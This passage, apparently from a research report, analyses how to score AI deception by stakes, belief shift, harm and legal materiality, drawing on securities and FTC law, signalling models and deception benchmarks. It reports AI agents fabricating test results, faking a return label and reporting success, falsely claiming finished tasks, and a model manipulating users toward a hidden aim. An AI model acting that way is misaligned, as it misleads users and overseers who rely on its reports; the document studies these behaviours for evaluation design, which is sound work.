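Both terms use the true state, because a false belief changes what she does but not what the van is worth. The result is never negative, since no action beats the best one. A lie that leads her to the best action scores zero, so subtracting stakes would not raise a model's reward for telling white lies.

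| Statement | Best action given the truth | Action if she believed the statement | Stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "The engine is sound" | Decline ($0) | Buy (−$5,000) | $5,000 |
| 2. "It has had one owner" | Decline ($0) | Decline ($0) | $0 |
| 3. "It passed its inspection" | Decline ($0) | Buy (−$5,000) | $5,000 |
| 4. "The engine is sound" (the bank's inspection stops the sale) | Decline ($0) | Buy (−$5,000) | $5,000 |

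The inspection remark scores $5,000 because a buyer who believes it also infers that the engine is probably sound. If she believed the claim about the owners, she would value the van at $8,900 instead of $8,800, which is still below the price.

### Expected harm

If the buyer acts on the statement, she loses the full stakes, and if she ignores it and declines, she loses nothing. The expected harm is therefore p × stakes, where p is the probability that she acts on the statement. A judge can compute this as soon as the seller has spoken, long before a real buyer would discover the fault.

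If banks require inspections for seven buyers in ten, as before, and every buyer believes the seller, then p is 0.3. The expected harm of the engine lie is then $1,500, which equals the average realized loss but doesn't vary with individual outcomes.

Stakes and expected harm differ most when the listener is skeptical. If a seller lies about an engine to a buyer who never believes sellers, the stakes are $5,000 but the expected harm is zero. A penalty based on stakes therefore punishes the attempt to deceive, while one based on belief shift or realized harm would not.

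An estimate of p should exclude approvals that would have happened without the lie. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), one AI agent tries to win another's approval, sometimes by lying. The second agent approved in 44% of transcripts where the first told a falsehood and later acknowledged it, 40% where it told one without acknowledging it, and 27% where it made no false claim. If a wrong approval cost $5,000, multiplying by 0.44 would give $2,200, while multiplying by the 0.17 increase over transcripts with no false claim would give $850. Even that increase may not be due to the lies, because some models playing the first agent lied far more often than others and may also have been more persuasive in other ways.

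The same problem arises with the van if its price is $8,500, which the buyer would pay whatever the seller said. The formula then assigns stakes of $4,500 to the lie about the owners. As with harm, comparing that lie with the truth about the owners reduces the score to zero.

### Materiality in law

The legal test closest to stakes is materiality. Roughly, a false statement is material if it is important enough to affect the decision of the person it is aimed at.

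The standard definition of a material fact in securities law comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries owned 34% of TSC and wanted to buy all TSC's assets. The two companies sent TSC's shareholders a joint statement recommending the deal, and a shareholder sued over facts it left out. An appeals court had treated a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The Supreme Court thought this bar was too low, partly because managers afraid of liability would bury shareholders in trivial information. It required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important in deciding how to vote.

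A shareholder can show that a fact is material without proving that it would have changed anyone's vote, so materiality is broader than stakes in this respect. For example, a reasonable buyer might seriously consider how many owners a van has had but decline the van whatever the number. A lie about the number of owners could then be material even though its stakes are zero.

What the listener already knows also matters. The statement to TSC's shareholders did not mention that National's president chaired TSC's board. The Court would not call this omission material without a trial, because the statement prominently disclosed that National owned 34% of TSC's shares and had nominated five of its ten directors. The Court added that omitting those two facts would clearly have been material.

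*Basic v. Levinson* (1988) extended the test to events that may never happen. Basic publicly denied three times that it was negotiating a merger, while its officers were discussing one with Combustion Engineering. Basic's board later endorsed an offer of $46 a share, and investors who had already sold their shares sued. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the importance of such talks depends on the probability and magnitude of the merger. Evidence of probability includes board resolutions and instructions to investment bankers, and evidence of magnitude includes the size of the companies and the likely premium over the market price.

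The companies wanted a clear rule that talks become material only when the parties agree on the deal's price and structure. The Court refused, reasoning that any single decisive fact would cover too many cases or too few. It took a similar view in a later case about Matrixx, the maker of the cold remedy Zicam. According to Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Gives Guidance on Materiality Standard Under Federal Securities Laws*, the Court agreed that a possible link between the product and loss of smell could be material without being statistically significant.

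The probability in *Basic* is the chance that the concealed event happens, whereas p is the chance that the listener acts on the statement. Suppose the van's engine works, but the seller hides a 20% risk that it will soon fail, which would cut the van's value to the buyer by $8,000. Probability times magnitude is 0.2 × $8,000 = $1,600. A buyer who knew about the risk would value the van at $10,400 and still pay $9,000 for it, so if she can only buy or decline, the stakes are zero. With a 50% risk, she would value the van at $8,000 and decline, so the stakes would be $1,000. If she could also haggle, hiding even the 20% risk might cost her money, so the judge has to list the buyer's options carefully.

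To count as perjury, a lie under oath must also be material, which usually means that it has a natural tendency to influence the decision of the body hearing it. Like stakes, this test depends on what a lie could do, not what it did, so a witness can commit perjury even if no juror believes him. Some federal judges have recently applied the "natural tendency" wording to fraud as well, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *In Unanimous 'Kousisis' Decision, US Supreme Court Widens Scope for Federal Fraud*.

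In consumer law, the Federal Trade Commission's policy statement on deception (FTC, 1983) counts a misleading claim or omission as material if it is likely to affect a consumer's choice or conduct. The FTC regards injury and materiality as "different names for the same concept", because a consumer who would have chosen differently has probably suffered an injury. ANA (2025), training material on advertising law, still cites the statement and notes that the FTC need not prove actual injury. A seller who makes first contact through deception may break the law even if the buyer learns the truth before she pays. This rule would cover the engine lie that the inspector caught.

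### From a threshold to a scale

Materiality is a threshold test, so it can't rank lies for a graded penalty. A lie that costs a buyer $5,000 and one that costs her $50,000 can both be material. American fraud law uses materiality to determine whether a lie counts and loss to determine how long the sentence should be. In *Kousisis v. United States*, the Supreme Court held that a scheme can be wire fraud even if it neither causes nor aims at an economic loss, as the Congressional Research Service's *Kousisis v. United States and the Reach of Federal Fraud Statutes* (2025) explains. In such a scheme, the victim's injury is that she spent her money in reliance on lies.

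Judges have also avoided ruling on amounts. TSC's shareholders could have calculated from the companies' statement that the deal paid a 27% premium over the market price of their preferred shares. The premium was 19% when calculated with earlier share prices and a lower value for part of the payment. The U.S. Supreme Court left for trial whether shareholders would have used the higher figure and whether the difference was material.

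The cases still offer some material for a scale, because the product of probability and magnitude in *Basic* is already a number. NYU Law's *Basic Inc. v. Levinson, 485 U.S. 224 (1988)*, a commentary on the case, criticizes the Court for not saying how large the product has to be, whether $1 million, $10 million or some other amount. The missing threshold matters less for a graded penalty, because the developer can use the product itself. The commentary also notes that jurors who know an event happened may overestimate how likely it was beforehand. A developer can reduce this bias by not telling the LLM judge how the conversation turned out.

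Prices are another source of numbers. The FTC accepts a price difference as evidence of materiality. If people pay more for the painkiller Anacin than for plain aspirin because they think it contains a special ingredient, the ingredient matters to them, and the size of the premium indicates how much. For the van, the premiums are $8,000 for a sound engine and $100 for a single owner.

The different wordings of materiality could also serve as grades. SCOTUSblog lists several that came up in *Kousisis*. One wording makes a lie material if a reasonable person would attach importance to it in deciding how to proceed. A stricter one requires the lie to go to the essence of the bargain. The lie about the owners might have some tendency to influence a buyer but fail the stricter test, while the engine lie would be material under every version. These grades would rank lies but not show how much worse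 one is than another. Dollar amounts are therefore the most useful of the options in the cases for setting penalties.

### Unknown stakes and many listeners

A speaker often doesn't know what the listener will do with his answer. Suppose nine callers in ten want to drive the van and would each lose $5,000 if the engine were faulty, while the tenth wants only the body panels and would lose nothing. If the seller can't tell them apart, the judge can charge him the average loss, 0.9 × $5,000 = $4,500, for lying to any of them about the engine. If a caller tells him she wants the panels, the judge can use her actual stakes. Another wording on SCOTUSblog's list supports this approach, because it covers what the defendant knew or should have known the recipient would find important.

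An AI system may give the same answer to many people who face different decisions. Suppose a shopping assistant falsely tells 1,000 people that a van model has no known engine faults. Ten of them are about to buy one, each with $5,000 at stake, and the rest are just curious. The stakes average $50 per person and total $50,000. If each person hears the lie in a separate conversation with its own penalty, the developer should base each penalty on the average, because the penalties together will then reflect the total. If the assistant publishes the claim once, in an article that all 1,000 people read, the developer should base the single penalty on the total.

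The same problem arises in securities law, where the listeners are investors. In *Basic*, the U.S. Supreme Court allowed courts to presume that investors had relied on the company's public statements, so each investor did not have to prove it. The Court reasoned that the price in a developed stock market reflects public information, including false information, and that everyone who trades relies on that price. Chatbot users do not share a price like this, so a developer would need evidence of how many of them act on the chatbot's answers.

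Averages can also hide a small group with a lot to lose. When a seller targets a particular group, such as terminally ill people, the FTC considers how the claim would affect a reasonable member of that group. A developer could likewise average over the people likely to ask a particular question instead of over all users. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together is much more likely than the average user to be about to take them.

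### Small changes near a decision

Stakes can jump when a small change in the situation reverses the listener's choice. The buyer would pay up to $8,900 for the van if she believed it had had one owner. At a price of $8,910, she would decline, and the stakes of the lie would be zero. At $8,890, with the same lie and the same faulty engine, she would buy the van and lose $4,890.

This jump is real, because the lie costs her thousands of dollars at the lower price. But a judge who is off by $20 about what the van is worth to her could get the score wrong by nearly $5,000. The seller is also unlikely to know her limit that precisely.

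Averaging over likely situations smooths out the jump. Suppose prices are spread evenly between $8,800 and $9,800, a range in which the buyer would decline if the seller said nothing. Believing the lie about the owners changes her choice in the 10% of cases where the price is below $8,900. Her average loss in those cases is $4,850, so the average stakes are $485. If a single owner were worth $200 to her instead of $100, the average stakes would be $980, about twice as much. Believing the engine lie leads her to buy at every price in the range, so its average stakes are $5,300.

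Levinstein's argument for the Brier score, described earlier, also averages losses over a range of prices. With enough different decisions, average stakes measure how far the listener's beliefs are from the truth, weighted by how much each belief matters to her. The developer still has to choose the range. If prices ran up to $20,000, both lies would score much lower, because the buyer would decline most of the vans even if she believed the seller.

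### Lies that change no immediate decision

Some lies matter because they weaken trust or oversight, even if nobody makes a worse choice immediately. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user's report that an AI agent on the coding platform Replit fabricated data and test results to conceal failures. If the judge considers only what the user does next, a lie like this may score close to zero.

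One reply is to treat checking as an action. Suppose an agent falsely reports that it has run a set of safety tests. Running them would cost the developer $500, and there is a 2% chance that they would reveal a fault that will otherwise cost $1 million. A developer who knew the tests had not been run would run them, because skipping them has an expected cost of $20,000. The stakes of the false report are therefore $19,500. The weakness of this reply is that the 2% and the $1 million are guesses, and the effect on trust in later reports is even harder to estimate in dollars.

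A developer could instead assign scores by category, with a high fixed score for any lie to the people overseeing the system. The FTC similarly presumes that certain claims are material, including express claims and those that significantly involve health or safety. It also presumes that a false claim is material if the seller knew it was false. Companies can offer evidence against these presumptions.

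Fixed categories are easy to apply and don't require the judge to guess what the listener will do. But they can also replace any real assessment. In a paper criticizing the FTC's case against Nomi, ICLE (2017) argues that the Commission no longer thinks it has to establish materiality, and warns that this will lead it to prioritize the wrong cases. Categories are also crude, since a lie about a hospital's parking charges and one about a drug dose both concern healthcare. They work better as a starting score that evidence about the particular decision can raise or lower.

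### Stakes in AI deception benchmarks

Benchmarks for deception in AI systems generally use stakes to choose scenarios, not to score answers. *DeceptionBench* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) contains 150 scenarios, 30 each in economy, healthcare, education, social interaction and entertainment. These domains were chosen partly because deception has more severe consequences in some than in others. But in tests of 14 models, GPT-4o labeled each model's reasoning and response only as honest or deceptive, so a fraudulent investment scheme and a fake celebrity endorsement count equally. Some versions of the scenarios add rewards or threats, but these are meant to induce the model to deceive and do not measure what the listener could lose.

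Models deceived less often in education and the economy than in entertainment and social interaction. This is poor evidence that they lie less when the stakes are higher, because a scenario's domain is only a rough guide to its stakes. Some social interaction scenarios involve misleading claims about equipment safety. Huang and colleagues think training may have taught the models more about accuracy and ethics in some domains than in others.

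*DecepEval* covers 28 professional domains. When Xu and colleagues added pressure, incentives or other inducements, nine models deceived more often in medical, legal and financial scenarios than in software engineering. This may be because the software tasks had tests that a program could run, which made the work easier to check. They include high-stakes requirements among the pressures that might provoke deception, but their judge gives only a yes-or-no label.

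Two other benchmarks use materiality as a threshold. *ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026) counts a misrepresentation only if correcting it would change the user's understanding, reliance or decision. In one of its four test conditions, the simulated user depends on the answer. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) covers everyday tasks such as shopping and email, and counts an agent's report as deceptive if it materially misleads the user. It sorts deceptive reports by kind (falsification, concealment or equivocation) rather than by severity.

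There are also graded scores, but they do not directly measure the listener's loss. *LH-Deception* (2025) rates the severity of deception from 0 to 4. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) compares a language model's ratings of how much is at stake with measures of deception by Llama-3.3-70B. Higher stakes were associated with more deception in two datasets, but the paper describes the overall relationship as still very unclear. It also suggests that GPT-4o may rate a situation as high-stakes because it recognizes pressure to lie. A developer who used such ratings to set penalties could therefore penalize lies told under pressure more heavily, even if the listener had no more to lose.

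To measure stakes, benchmark designers would have to specify the listener's options and what each is worth. In one *AgentDecept* task, a user asks an agent to return a cabinet and forward the return label to a friend. The label file is unreadable, so one agent writes a text file under the same name, sends it and reports that it has sent the printable label. If the user could get a new label by asking today, but would miss a $200 refund by believing the report, the stakes are $200. If the seller accepts returns at any time, the stakes may be only a wasted trip to the post office.

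## What a speaker does when each measure is penalized

The four measures score the van seller's statements as follows, with factual distance counted in steps from the truth.

| Statement | Factual distance | Belief shift | Harm | Stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "The engine is sound" (she buys) | 1 | 0.30 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| 2. "It has had one owner" | 4 | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| 3. "It passed its inspection" | 0 | 0.25 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
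| 4. "The engine is sound" (the bank's inspection stops the sale) | 1 | 0.30 | $0 | $5,000 |

Factual distance differs from every other measure on both the ownership lie and the inspection remark. It gives the lie the highest score of the four and the remark the lowest, because it doesn't account for how the buyer responds.

Belief shift and harm rank statements 3 and 4 in opposite orders, because the bank's inspector prevented the buyer's loss but not her false belief. Harm and stakes differ only on statement 4. Belief shift and stakes nearly match on these four statements, though they would not for a buyer who never believes sellers.

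These scores are for statements the seller has already made, and he may say something else once he pays a penalty. If the penalty is on factual distance, he can replace "The engine is sound" with "It passed its inspection", pay nothing and still sell the van. If the penalty is on belief shift, the same switch would save him little, since it lowers the score only from 0.30 to 0.25. A penalty on harm gives him no reason to avoid a lie that he expects an inspector to catch.

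If buyers know that sellers exaggerate, they will discount what sellers tell them, and sellers may then exaggerate more. Economists have modeled both responses together.

### A penalty on distance alone

In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik (2008) analyzed a speaker whose penalty grows as his claim gets further from the truth. In the van example, each seller knows his van's quality, a number from 0 to 1, and claims a number. He wants the buyer to overestimate the quality by a fixed amount, called his bias.

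In equilibrium, where neither side would gain by changing what it does, almost every seller exaggerates. The buyer knows how much sellers exaggerate and adjusts for it, so their lies do not mislead her on average, but sellers are still penalized for these lies. A seller who told the truth would do worse, because she would make the same adjustment and underestimate his van.

Sellers of the best vans cannot claim a quality above 1, so they all claim 1, and the buyer cannot tell exactly how good their vans are. In Kartik's main example, claims can reveal a van's exact quality only up to 1 − (1 − exp(−q))/q, where q is the weight of the penalty divided by the seller's bias. This limit is 0.37 when q is 1 and 0.90 when q is 10. A heavier penalty on lying therefore tends to leave the buyer better informed, and a very heavy one brings sellers' claims close to the truth.

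When only lies are penalized, a seller can avoid the penalty by saying nothing. Kartik shows that sellers won't necessarily stay silent, because in one equilibrium the buyer assumes the worst about any seller who does. This works only if the buyer notices what the seller has left out.

### Separate penalties for lying and deception

Kartik's seller can always find words that match the facts exactly. Bertomeu and Cheynel drop this assumption and add a penalty for false beliefs. Suppose that sellers fill in a standard checklist, which gives each van a score in thousands of dollars above or below the average van. The checklist is imperfect. For example, it gives credit for a passed inspection even if a fault developed later. The seller's payoff is

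u = P(r) − (c/2)(r − s − x)² − (e/2)(P(r) − E(θ|s))²

where:

- θ is the van's true condition, and s is the seller's private information about it.
- E(θ|s) is the seller's own best estimate of θ.
- x is the language noise, the amount by which the checklist flatters the van. It is negative if the checklist undersells the van.
- r is the score he reports. The literally truthful score is s + x.
- P(r) is the buyer's estimate of θ after she hears r.
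- c is the weight of the lying cost, and e is the weight of the deception cost.

The seller gains from a higher estimate and is penalized for departing from the checklist and for any error in the buyer's belief. The deception penalty depends on how wrong the buyer is after the statement, whereas belief shift also subtracts how wrong she was before it.

Suppose the seller knows the van's condition exactly, so s = θ. The condition and the language noise are independent normal variables, each with mean 0 and variance 1. We can then find the equilibrium in four steps.

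1. Assume that the buyer raises her estimate by β for each extra point in the score.
2. Find the score that gives the seller the highest payoff for that β.
3. Find the weight a rational buyer would give to scores chosen in this way.
4. Solve for the β at which the two sides agree. In this example it is the positive solution of eβ² + (2c − e)β − c = 0.

The average exaggeration is then β/c. The buyer's remaining uncertainty, which is the variance of the van's condition once she knows the score, is (1 − β) × c/(c + eβ²), compared with 1 if she heard nothing.

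| Lying cost c | Deception cost e | Share of language noise passed on | Average exaggeration | Remaining uncertainty | Seller's average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.28 | 0.81 | 0.05 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.27 |

With no deception cost, the seller reports the truthful checklist score plus 0.5. The buyer subtracts the 0.5, but she can't tell a good van from one the checklist overrates, so she halves the result. Raising c to 4 would cut the exaggeration to 0.125, but she would learn nothing more because the seller would still pass on all the checklist's noise.

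A deception cost, e, gives the seller a reason to correct for the checklist. Suppose a van is worth $1,000 less than average and the checklist flatters it by $1,000, so the truthful score is 0. When c is 1 and e is 0, the seller reports 0.5 and the buyer concludes that the van is average, which is $1,000 too high. When e is 4, he reports −0.09 and she values the van at about $720 below average, which is only $280 too high.

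Average exaggeration still rises with e. The scores are now more informative, so the buyer gives them more weight, and each extra point is worth more to the seller. The deception cost doesn't restrain him, because she expects the exaggeration and subtracts it. Telling the truth could even mislead her. If c is 1, e is 0 and an average van has an accurate checklist, the truthful score of 0 would lead her to value the van at $250 below average. The usual exaggerated score of 0.5 would lead her to value it correctly.

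Raising the lying cost c, which penalizes literal falsity, reduces exaggeration but leaves the listener less informed. When e is 1, increasing c from 1 to 4 cuts the average exaggeration from 0.62 to 0.13 but raises the remaining uncertainty from 0.28 to 0.44. Penalizing false belief has the opposite effects. A developer who tracked only how far a model's statements were from the literal truth could therefore see that measure improve while users understood less.

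This result differs from Kartik's because the language is noisy. If the checklist were perfect, a large penalty for lying would make sellers report the truth almost exactly, and buyers would learn it.

### Very small and very large penalties

If a developer keeps the deception cost but reduces the lying cost, the buyer learns more, but the seller exaggerates more and incurs larger penalties. With e still at 1 and c reduced to 0.1, the remaining uncertainty drops to 0.01, so the buyer learns almost everything the seller knows. But the seller now exaggerates by $9,100 on average, and his average penalty rises from 0.38 to 4.2. At c = 0.01, the exaggeration is about $99,000. As c approaches zero, the buyer's information becomes complete while the exaggeration and the penalties grow without limit. Bertomeu and Cheynel expect that a speaker in this position would refuse to communicate if he could.

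At a lying cost of zero, the equilibrium no longer exists, because the seller would always want the buyer's estimate to be 1/e above the truth, and a rational buyer's estimates cannot always be too high. In the only equilibrium of this linear kind, the buyer ignores the score. Sellers can still convey some information by sorting vans into broad categories such as "poor", "fair" and "good".

A language model starts its training with words that already have meanings, so it would not begin at this breakdown. The result is more useful as a warning about long training with a listener that keeps adapting. If nothing ties the words to their ordinary meanings, the two models could drift into a code that human users would misread.

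With scores of this kind, combining a very high deception cost with a moderate lying cost gets close to full revelation with the smallest penalties. As the deception cost e grows, the seller's average penalty in the example approaches ½(c + 1/c), where c is the lying cost. The c part comes from departing from the checklist to correct its errors, so a lying cost that is too high punishes the seller for giving the buyer a more accurate picture than the checklist does. The 1/c part comes from exaggerating. The total is lowest at c = 1, where it equals 1, and it is 2.125 if c is either 4 or 0.25.

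Dropping the lying cost and using very fine categories would do slightly better here, with an average penalty approaching 0.89. Bertomeu and Cheynel show that this ranking reverses when the language is more precise or the listener starts out more uncertain. In the example, a lying cost would be worthwhile if the standard deviation of the language noise were below about 0.89 instead of 1.

The seller's penalties matter to a developer even though no money is involved. A large expected penalty for any informative answer gives a model an incentive to refuse or to answer vaguely, as long as refusing carries a smaller penalty.

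### Penalizing statements that are both untrue and misleading

Bertomeu and Cheynel also consider a penalty that depends on lying and deception together. They subtract a further term from the seller's payoff:

(k/2)(r − s − x)(P(r) − E(θ|s))

The combined term multiplies the literal overstatement by the error in the buyer's belief, with weight k. It raises the seller's penalty if his score is too high and the buyer is too optimistic, and lowers it if the two errors have opposite signs. The signs differ for the flattered van above, where he reports slightly less than the truthful score to correct the checklist and she is still a little too optimistic. A separate lying cost penalizes him for that correction, and the combined term offsets part of that penalty.

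In the example with c = 1 and e = 4, adding the combined term with k = 4 lowers the average exaggeration from 0.81 to 0.30 and the seller's average penalty from 0.71 to 0.045. The buyer is somewhat less informed, as the remaining uncertainty rises from 0.05 to 0.10. With c = 1, e = 100 and k = 20, the remaining uncertainty is below 0.01 and the average penalty is 0.004, compared with 0.985 without the combined term. Bertomeu and Cheynel prove that the right combination of weights can bring communication as close as desired to full revelation while the speaker's expected penalty shrinks toward zero.

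The combined term can't do this alone. If c and e are both close to zero, the seller passes on half the language noise and the remaining uncertainty is 0.15, which is better than the 0.50 left by a lying cost alone. Raising k only reduces exaggeration.

The combined term alone would also work poorly for the van seller's four statements. The inspection remark contains no literal falsehood, and the ownership lie causes no false belief, so both would score zero. A developer has to keep a separate deception penalty to cover misleading truths and a separate lying penalty to cover failed lies.

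The discount can also be abused. Bertomeu and Cheynel cap k² at 4ce when they look for the best policy, so that the total penalty can't become negative. At that cap, the total equals half the square of (√c × literal error + √e × belief error). A seller who overstates the score therefore faces no penalty if the buyer ends up too pessimistic by a matching amount. This is harmless if the judge measures both errors well, but a judge who got the sign of the belief error wrong would reward the worst statements.

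### What the judge and the listener know

The deception cost requires a judge who knows the truth or will learn it later. Bertomeu and Cheynel also consider a judge who sees only the report and the checklist and has to infer the van's condition. With such a judge, the seller passes on all the language noise, and the deception cost no longer makes the buyer better informed. As with harm, this is less of a problem in simulated conversations, where the developer has written the facts.

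The model also assumes that the buyer knows how much the seller gains from a higher estimate. If this gain varies between sellers and she can't observe it, she can't subtract the exaggeration exactly, so some of the differences between scores reflect differences in the sellers' gains. A penalty for lying reduces this noise but increases the noise from the checklist.

The effect on the buyer depends on which source matters more. Suppose e is 1 and the seller's gain from each extra unit in her estimate has a variance of 1. The buyer's remaining uncertainty is 0.38 when c is 0.1, falls to 0.33 when c is 0.5 and rises to 0.44 when c is 4. So raising a very low lying cost can leave the buyer better informed.

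People often know even less about the motives of an AI system. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from a language model that was pursuing a harmful hidden aim. Some used an interface that pointed out the model's manipulative tactics and hidden incentives during the conversation, and their beliefs shifted 78% less toward the model's aim than other participants' beliefs did. People without the warnings therefore did not fully discount the advice. The interface disclosed tactics and incentives together, so the experiment cannot show how much disclosing the incentives alone would have helped.

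Knowing the speaker's incentives may not be enough either. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) cites experiments in which listeners trusted biased messages too much even though they knew the sender's incentives.

Trust also varies with the kind of question. The 1,035 American and British participants in *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) reported moderate to high trust in AI for information but were more skeptical of relying on it for advice. People who say they trust an adviser do not always act on its advice. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that participants rated AI advisers as more trustworthy than human ones, but their donations were no different from those of people who had received no advice. A developer should expect some users to discount what an AI tells them and others not to.

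### A listener who takes statements at face value

The conclusions change if the buyer believes whatever score she hears, so that P(r) = r and each extra point raises her estimate by a full point. The seller's best report is then s + (1 + cx)/(c + e). His average exaggeration is 1/(c + e), and her average squared error is (1 + c²)/(c + e)². We can compare her error directly with the remaining uncertainty of a buyer who discounts, since that is also an average squared error.

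| c | e | Exaggeration, buyer discounts | Squared error, buyer discounts | Exaggeration, face value | Squared error, face value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.81 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.68 |

A higher deception cost now reduces both exaggeration and error, because exaggeration misleads this buyer and so incurs the penalty for false beliefs. The trade-off in Bertomeu and Cheynel's main result, where the same penalty increases exaggeration, depends on a listener who sees through the exaggeration.

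The lying cost still reduces exaggeration, but its effect on her error depends on the deception cost. With no deception cost, raising c from 1 to 4 cuts her squared error from 2 to about 1.06. With e at 1, the same increase raises her error from 0.50 to 0.68, because the seller passes on more of the checklist's mistakes. In general, a higher lying cost reduces her error until c reaches 1/e and increases it after that. With a lying cost alone, her squared error stays above 1 however large c becomes, so she would do better to ignore the seller's scores and assume that every van is average, which gives an error of 1.

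For trusting users, the case for penalizing false belief is therefore stronger than the main model implies. A moderate penalty on literal falsity is a useful backup when the judge cannot measure beliefs well.

Audiences usually contain both trusting and skeptical listeners. In *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007) analyzed a speaker who addresses a whole group, faces no penalty for lying and cares about the group's average response. If he wants the average estimate to be $500 too high, he exaggerates by $1,000 when half the listeners take him at face value and by $5,000 when only one in ten does. In both cases, the skeptics correctly subtract the exaggeration and the trusting listeners believe all of it. Warnings that teach most users to discount a model's claims could therefore leave the remaining users worse off, if the model adjusts its claims to the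 average response.

Trusting listeners may learn to discount what they hear. Bertomeu and Cheynel show that if the two sides repeatedly adjust to each other, a buyer who starts by taking scores at face value ends up at the equilibrium. With c and e both at 1, the weight she gives to each point falls from 1 to 0.80, then 0.70, then 0.65, and approaches 0.62. But to learn this way, she has to find out how good the vans really were, and a user who asks a chatbot a single question may never find out whether the answer was right.

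In training, the same process can stop the deception penalty from discouraging exaggeration, because a simulated buyer who learns how much the seller exaggerates is no longer misled. With c at 1 and e at 4, training would produce a seller who adds about $810 on average. A real user who took his scores at face value would have an average squared error of 0.76, compared with 0.08 if the seller had trained with a buyer who did the same. Training with a listener whose trust stays fixed, like the naive one that Abdulhai and colleagues describe, avoids this problem.

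Current models exaggerate in a way an informed reader could undo. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models a number between 0 and 1 and told them they would do best if the reader's guess was higher than the truth by a stated bias. There was no penalty for exaggerating. The models mostly reported the true number plus the bias, although theory predicts vague answers in this game. When the bias was 0.01, 99.5% of their reports were within 0.002 of that sum.

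A reader who knows the bias can subtract it and lose nothing, but anyone who takes the report at face value is wrong by the full bias. Hasani Balyani and colleagues prompted the models but did not train them on the payoffs, so the experiment does not show how the models would respond to penalties.

A penalty on stakes would depend less on how trusting the listener is. Bertomeu and Cheynel do not model one, but we can extend their example. Suppose the buyer's loss from taking the score at face value is the squared gap between the score and the van's true condition, and the seller pays a penalty of g/2 times that loss. His best report is then the true condition plus 1/g, whether or not the buyer discounts it. A buyer who discounts the score learns the condition exactly, while one who takes it at face value is off by 1/g, or $250 if g is 4.

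This works because the penalty compares the score with the van, not with the checklist, so the seller has no reason to pass on the checklist's mistakes. But the judge has to know the van's condition and what the buyer would conclude if she took the statement at face value. Her conclusion is obvious when the statement is a score in dollars, but when it is "It passed its inspection", the judge has to decide how much a trusting buyer would infer about the engine.

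## How LLM judges score severity and where they disagree

A score in dollars is easy to compare with a van's true condition, but most deceptions are sentences. Researchers usually have an LLM judge grade these using a rubric that describes each grade, so the result depends on the rubric's criteria and on which model applies them.

### What the rubrics ask for

In *LH-Deception*, one language model works through 14 linked consulting tasks for a startup while another supervises it. Random events give the first model reasons to hide problems. In one event, investors threaten to withdraw $500,000 unless they get a report within two weeks. GPT-5 then reads the whole record and labels each exchange as deceptive or not. It also grades severity from 0 to 4 and separately rates its own confidence.

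The paper describes severity as the "perceived magnitude or deliberateness" of the deceptive act, but magnitude and deliberateness are different properties. The van seller knows how many owners the van has had as surely as he knows the engine is faulty, so his lies about them are equally deliberate, but only the engine lie could cost the buyer $5,000.

GPT-5's instructions describe the grades in other terms again:

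| Grade | Description, shortened |
|---|---|
| 0 | No deception |
| 1 | Minor or ambiguous, possibly an honest oversight, with minimal impact |
| 2 | Clear but limited, and leaves the main conclusions unchanged |
| 3 | Significant, and materially affects decisions or understanding |
| 4 | Severe, and risks catastrophic decisions or harm |

Grade 1 combines doubt about the speaker's intent with a small effect, so a statement that might be an honest oversight but could cost the listener a fortune has no obvious place on the scale. GPT-5 is also instructed to express uncertainty through its confidence rating, so the same doubt can lower both the grade and the confidence rating. Grade 3 resembles the legal test of materiality, while grade 4 is closer to a measure of the stakes.

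Two careful judges could therefore disagree about "It has had one owner". By the table, the lie is a 2 at most, because it is clearly false but changes nothing, but by the paper's definition it could be a 4, because the seller lied deliberately and was off by four owners. The engine lie is at least a 3. It is a 4 if a $5,000 loss counts as catastrophic, but the instructions set no dollar threshold.

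Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, grade a narrower kind of lie, an AI agent's false claim to have completed a task. They rerun the benchmark's own grading program on the agent's saved work and count a claim of success as false if the work fails. GPT-5.5 then sorts the false claims into "hard" and "soft" by a majority of three votes. A claim is hard if the agent reported the work as verified and there is a concrete defect, such as a missing file, and soft if there is no such evidence. In a typical soft claim, the agent says that every check passed when its own figures were already below the required standard.

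This distinction is useful because a judge can look for the defect in the record. But it describes the state of the work, not the speaker's intent or the listener's loss. An agent that sees its own failing figures and reports a pass is arguably more deliberate than one that never noticed a missing file, yet the first agent's claim is classed as soft and the second's as hard. Sediqin and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows that a report was false, but not that the agent knew it.

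The distinction between hard and soft false claims also separates few cases for most agents. Of 174 confirmed false claims across five agents, 136 were hard and 38 were soft, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 29 of the soft ones. For each of the other four agents, between 88% and 96% of false claims were hard, so a penalty with only these two levels would treat nearly all of their false claims the same. A missing footnote and a missing safety report could both count as hard and so receive the same penalty.

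### Severity grades for 11 models

*LH-Deception* ran each of 11 models through the consulting tasks 20 times, with the same sequence of events for every model.

| Model | Share of exchanges with deception | Average grade, deceptive exchanges | Average grade, all exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21% | 2.46 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25% | 1.89 | 0.55 |
| Grok 4 | 30% | 1.96 | 0.70 |
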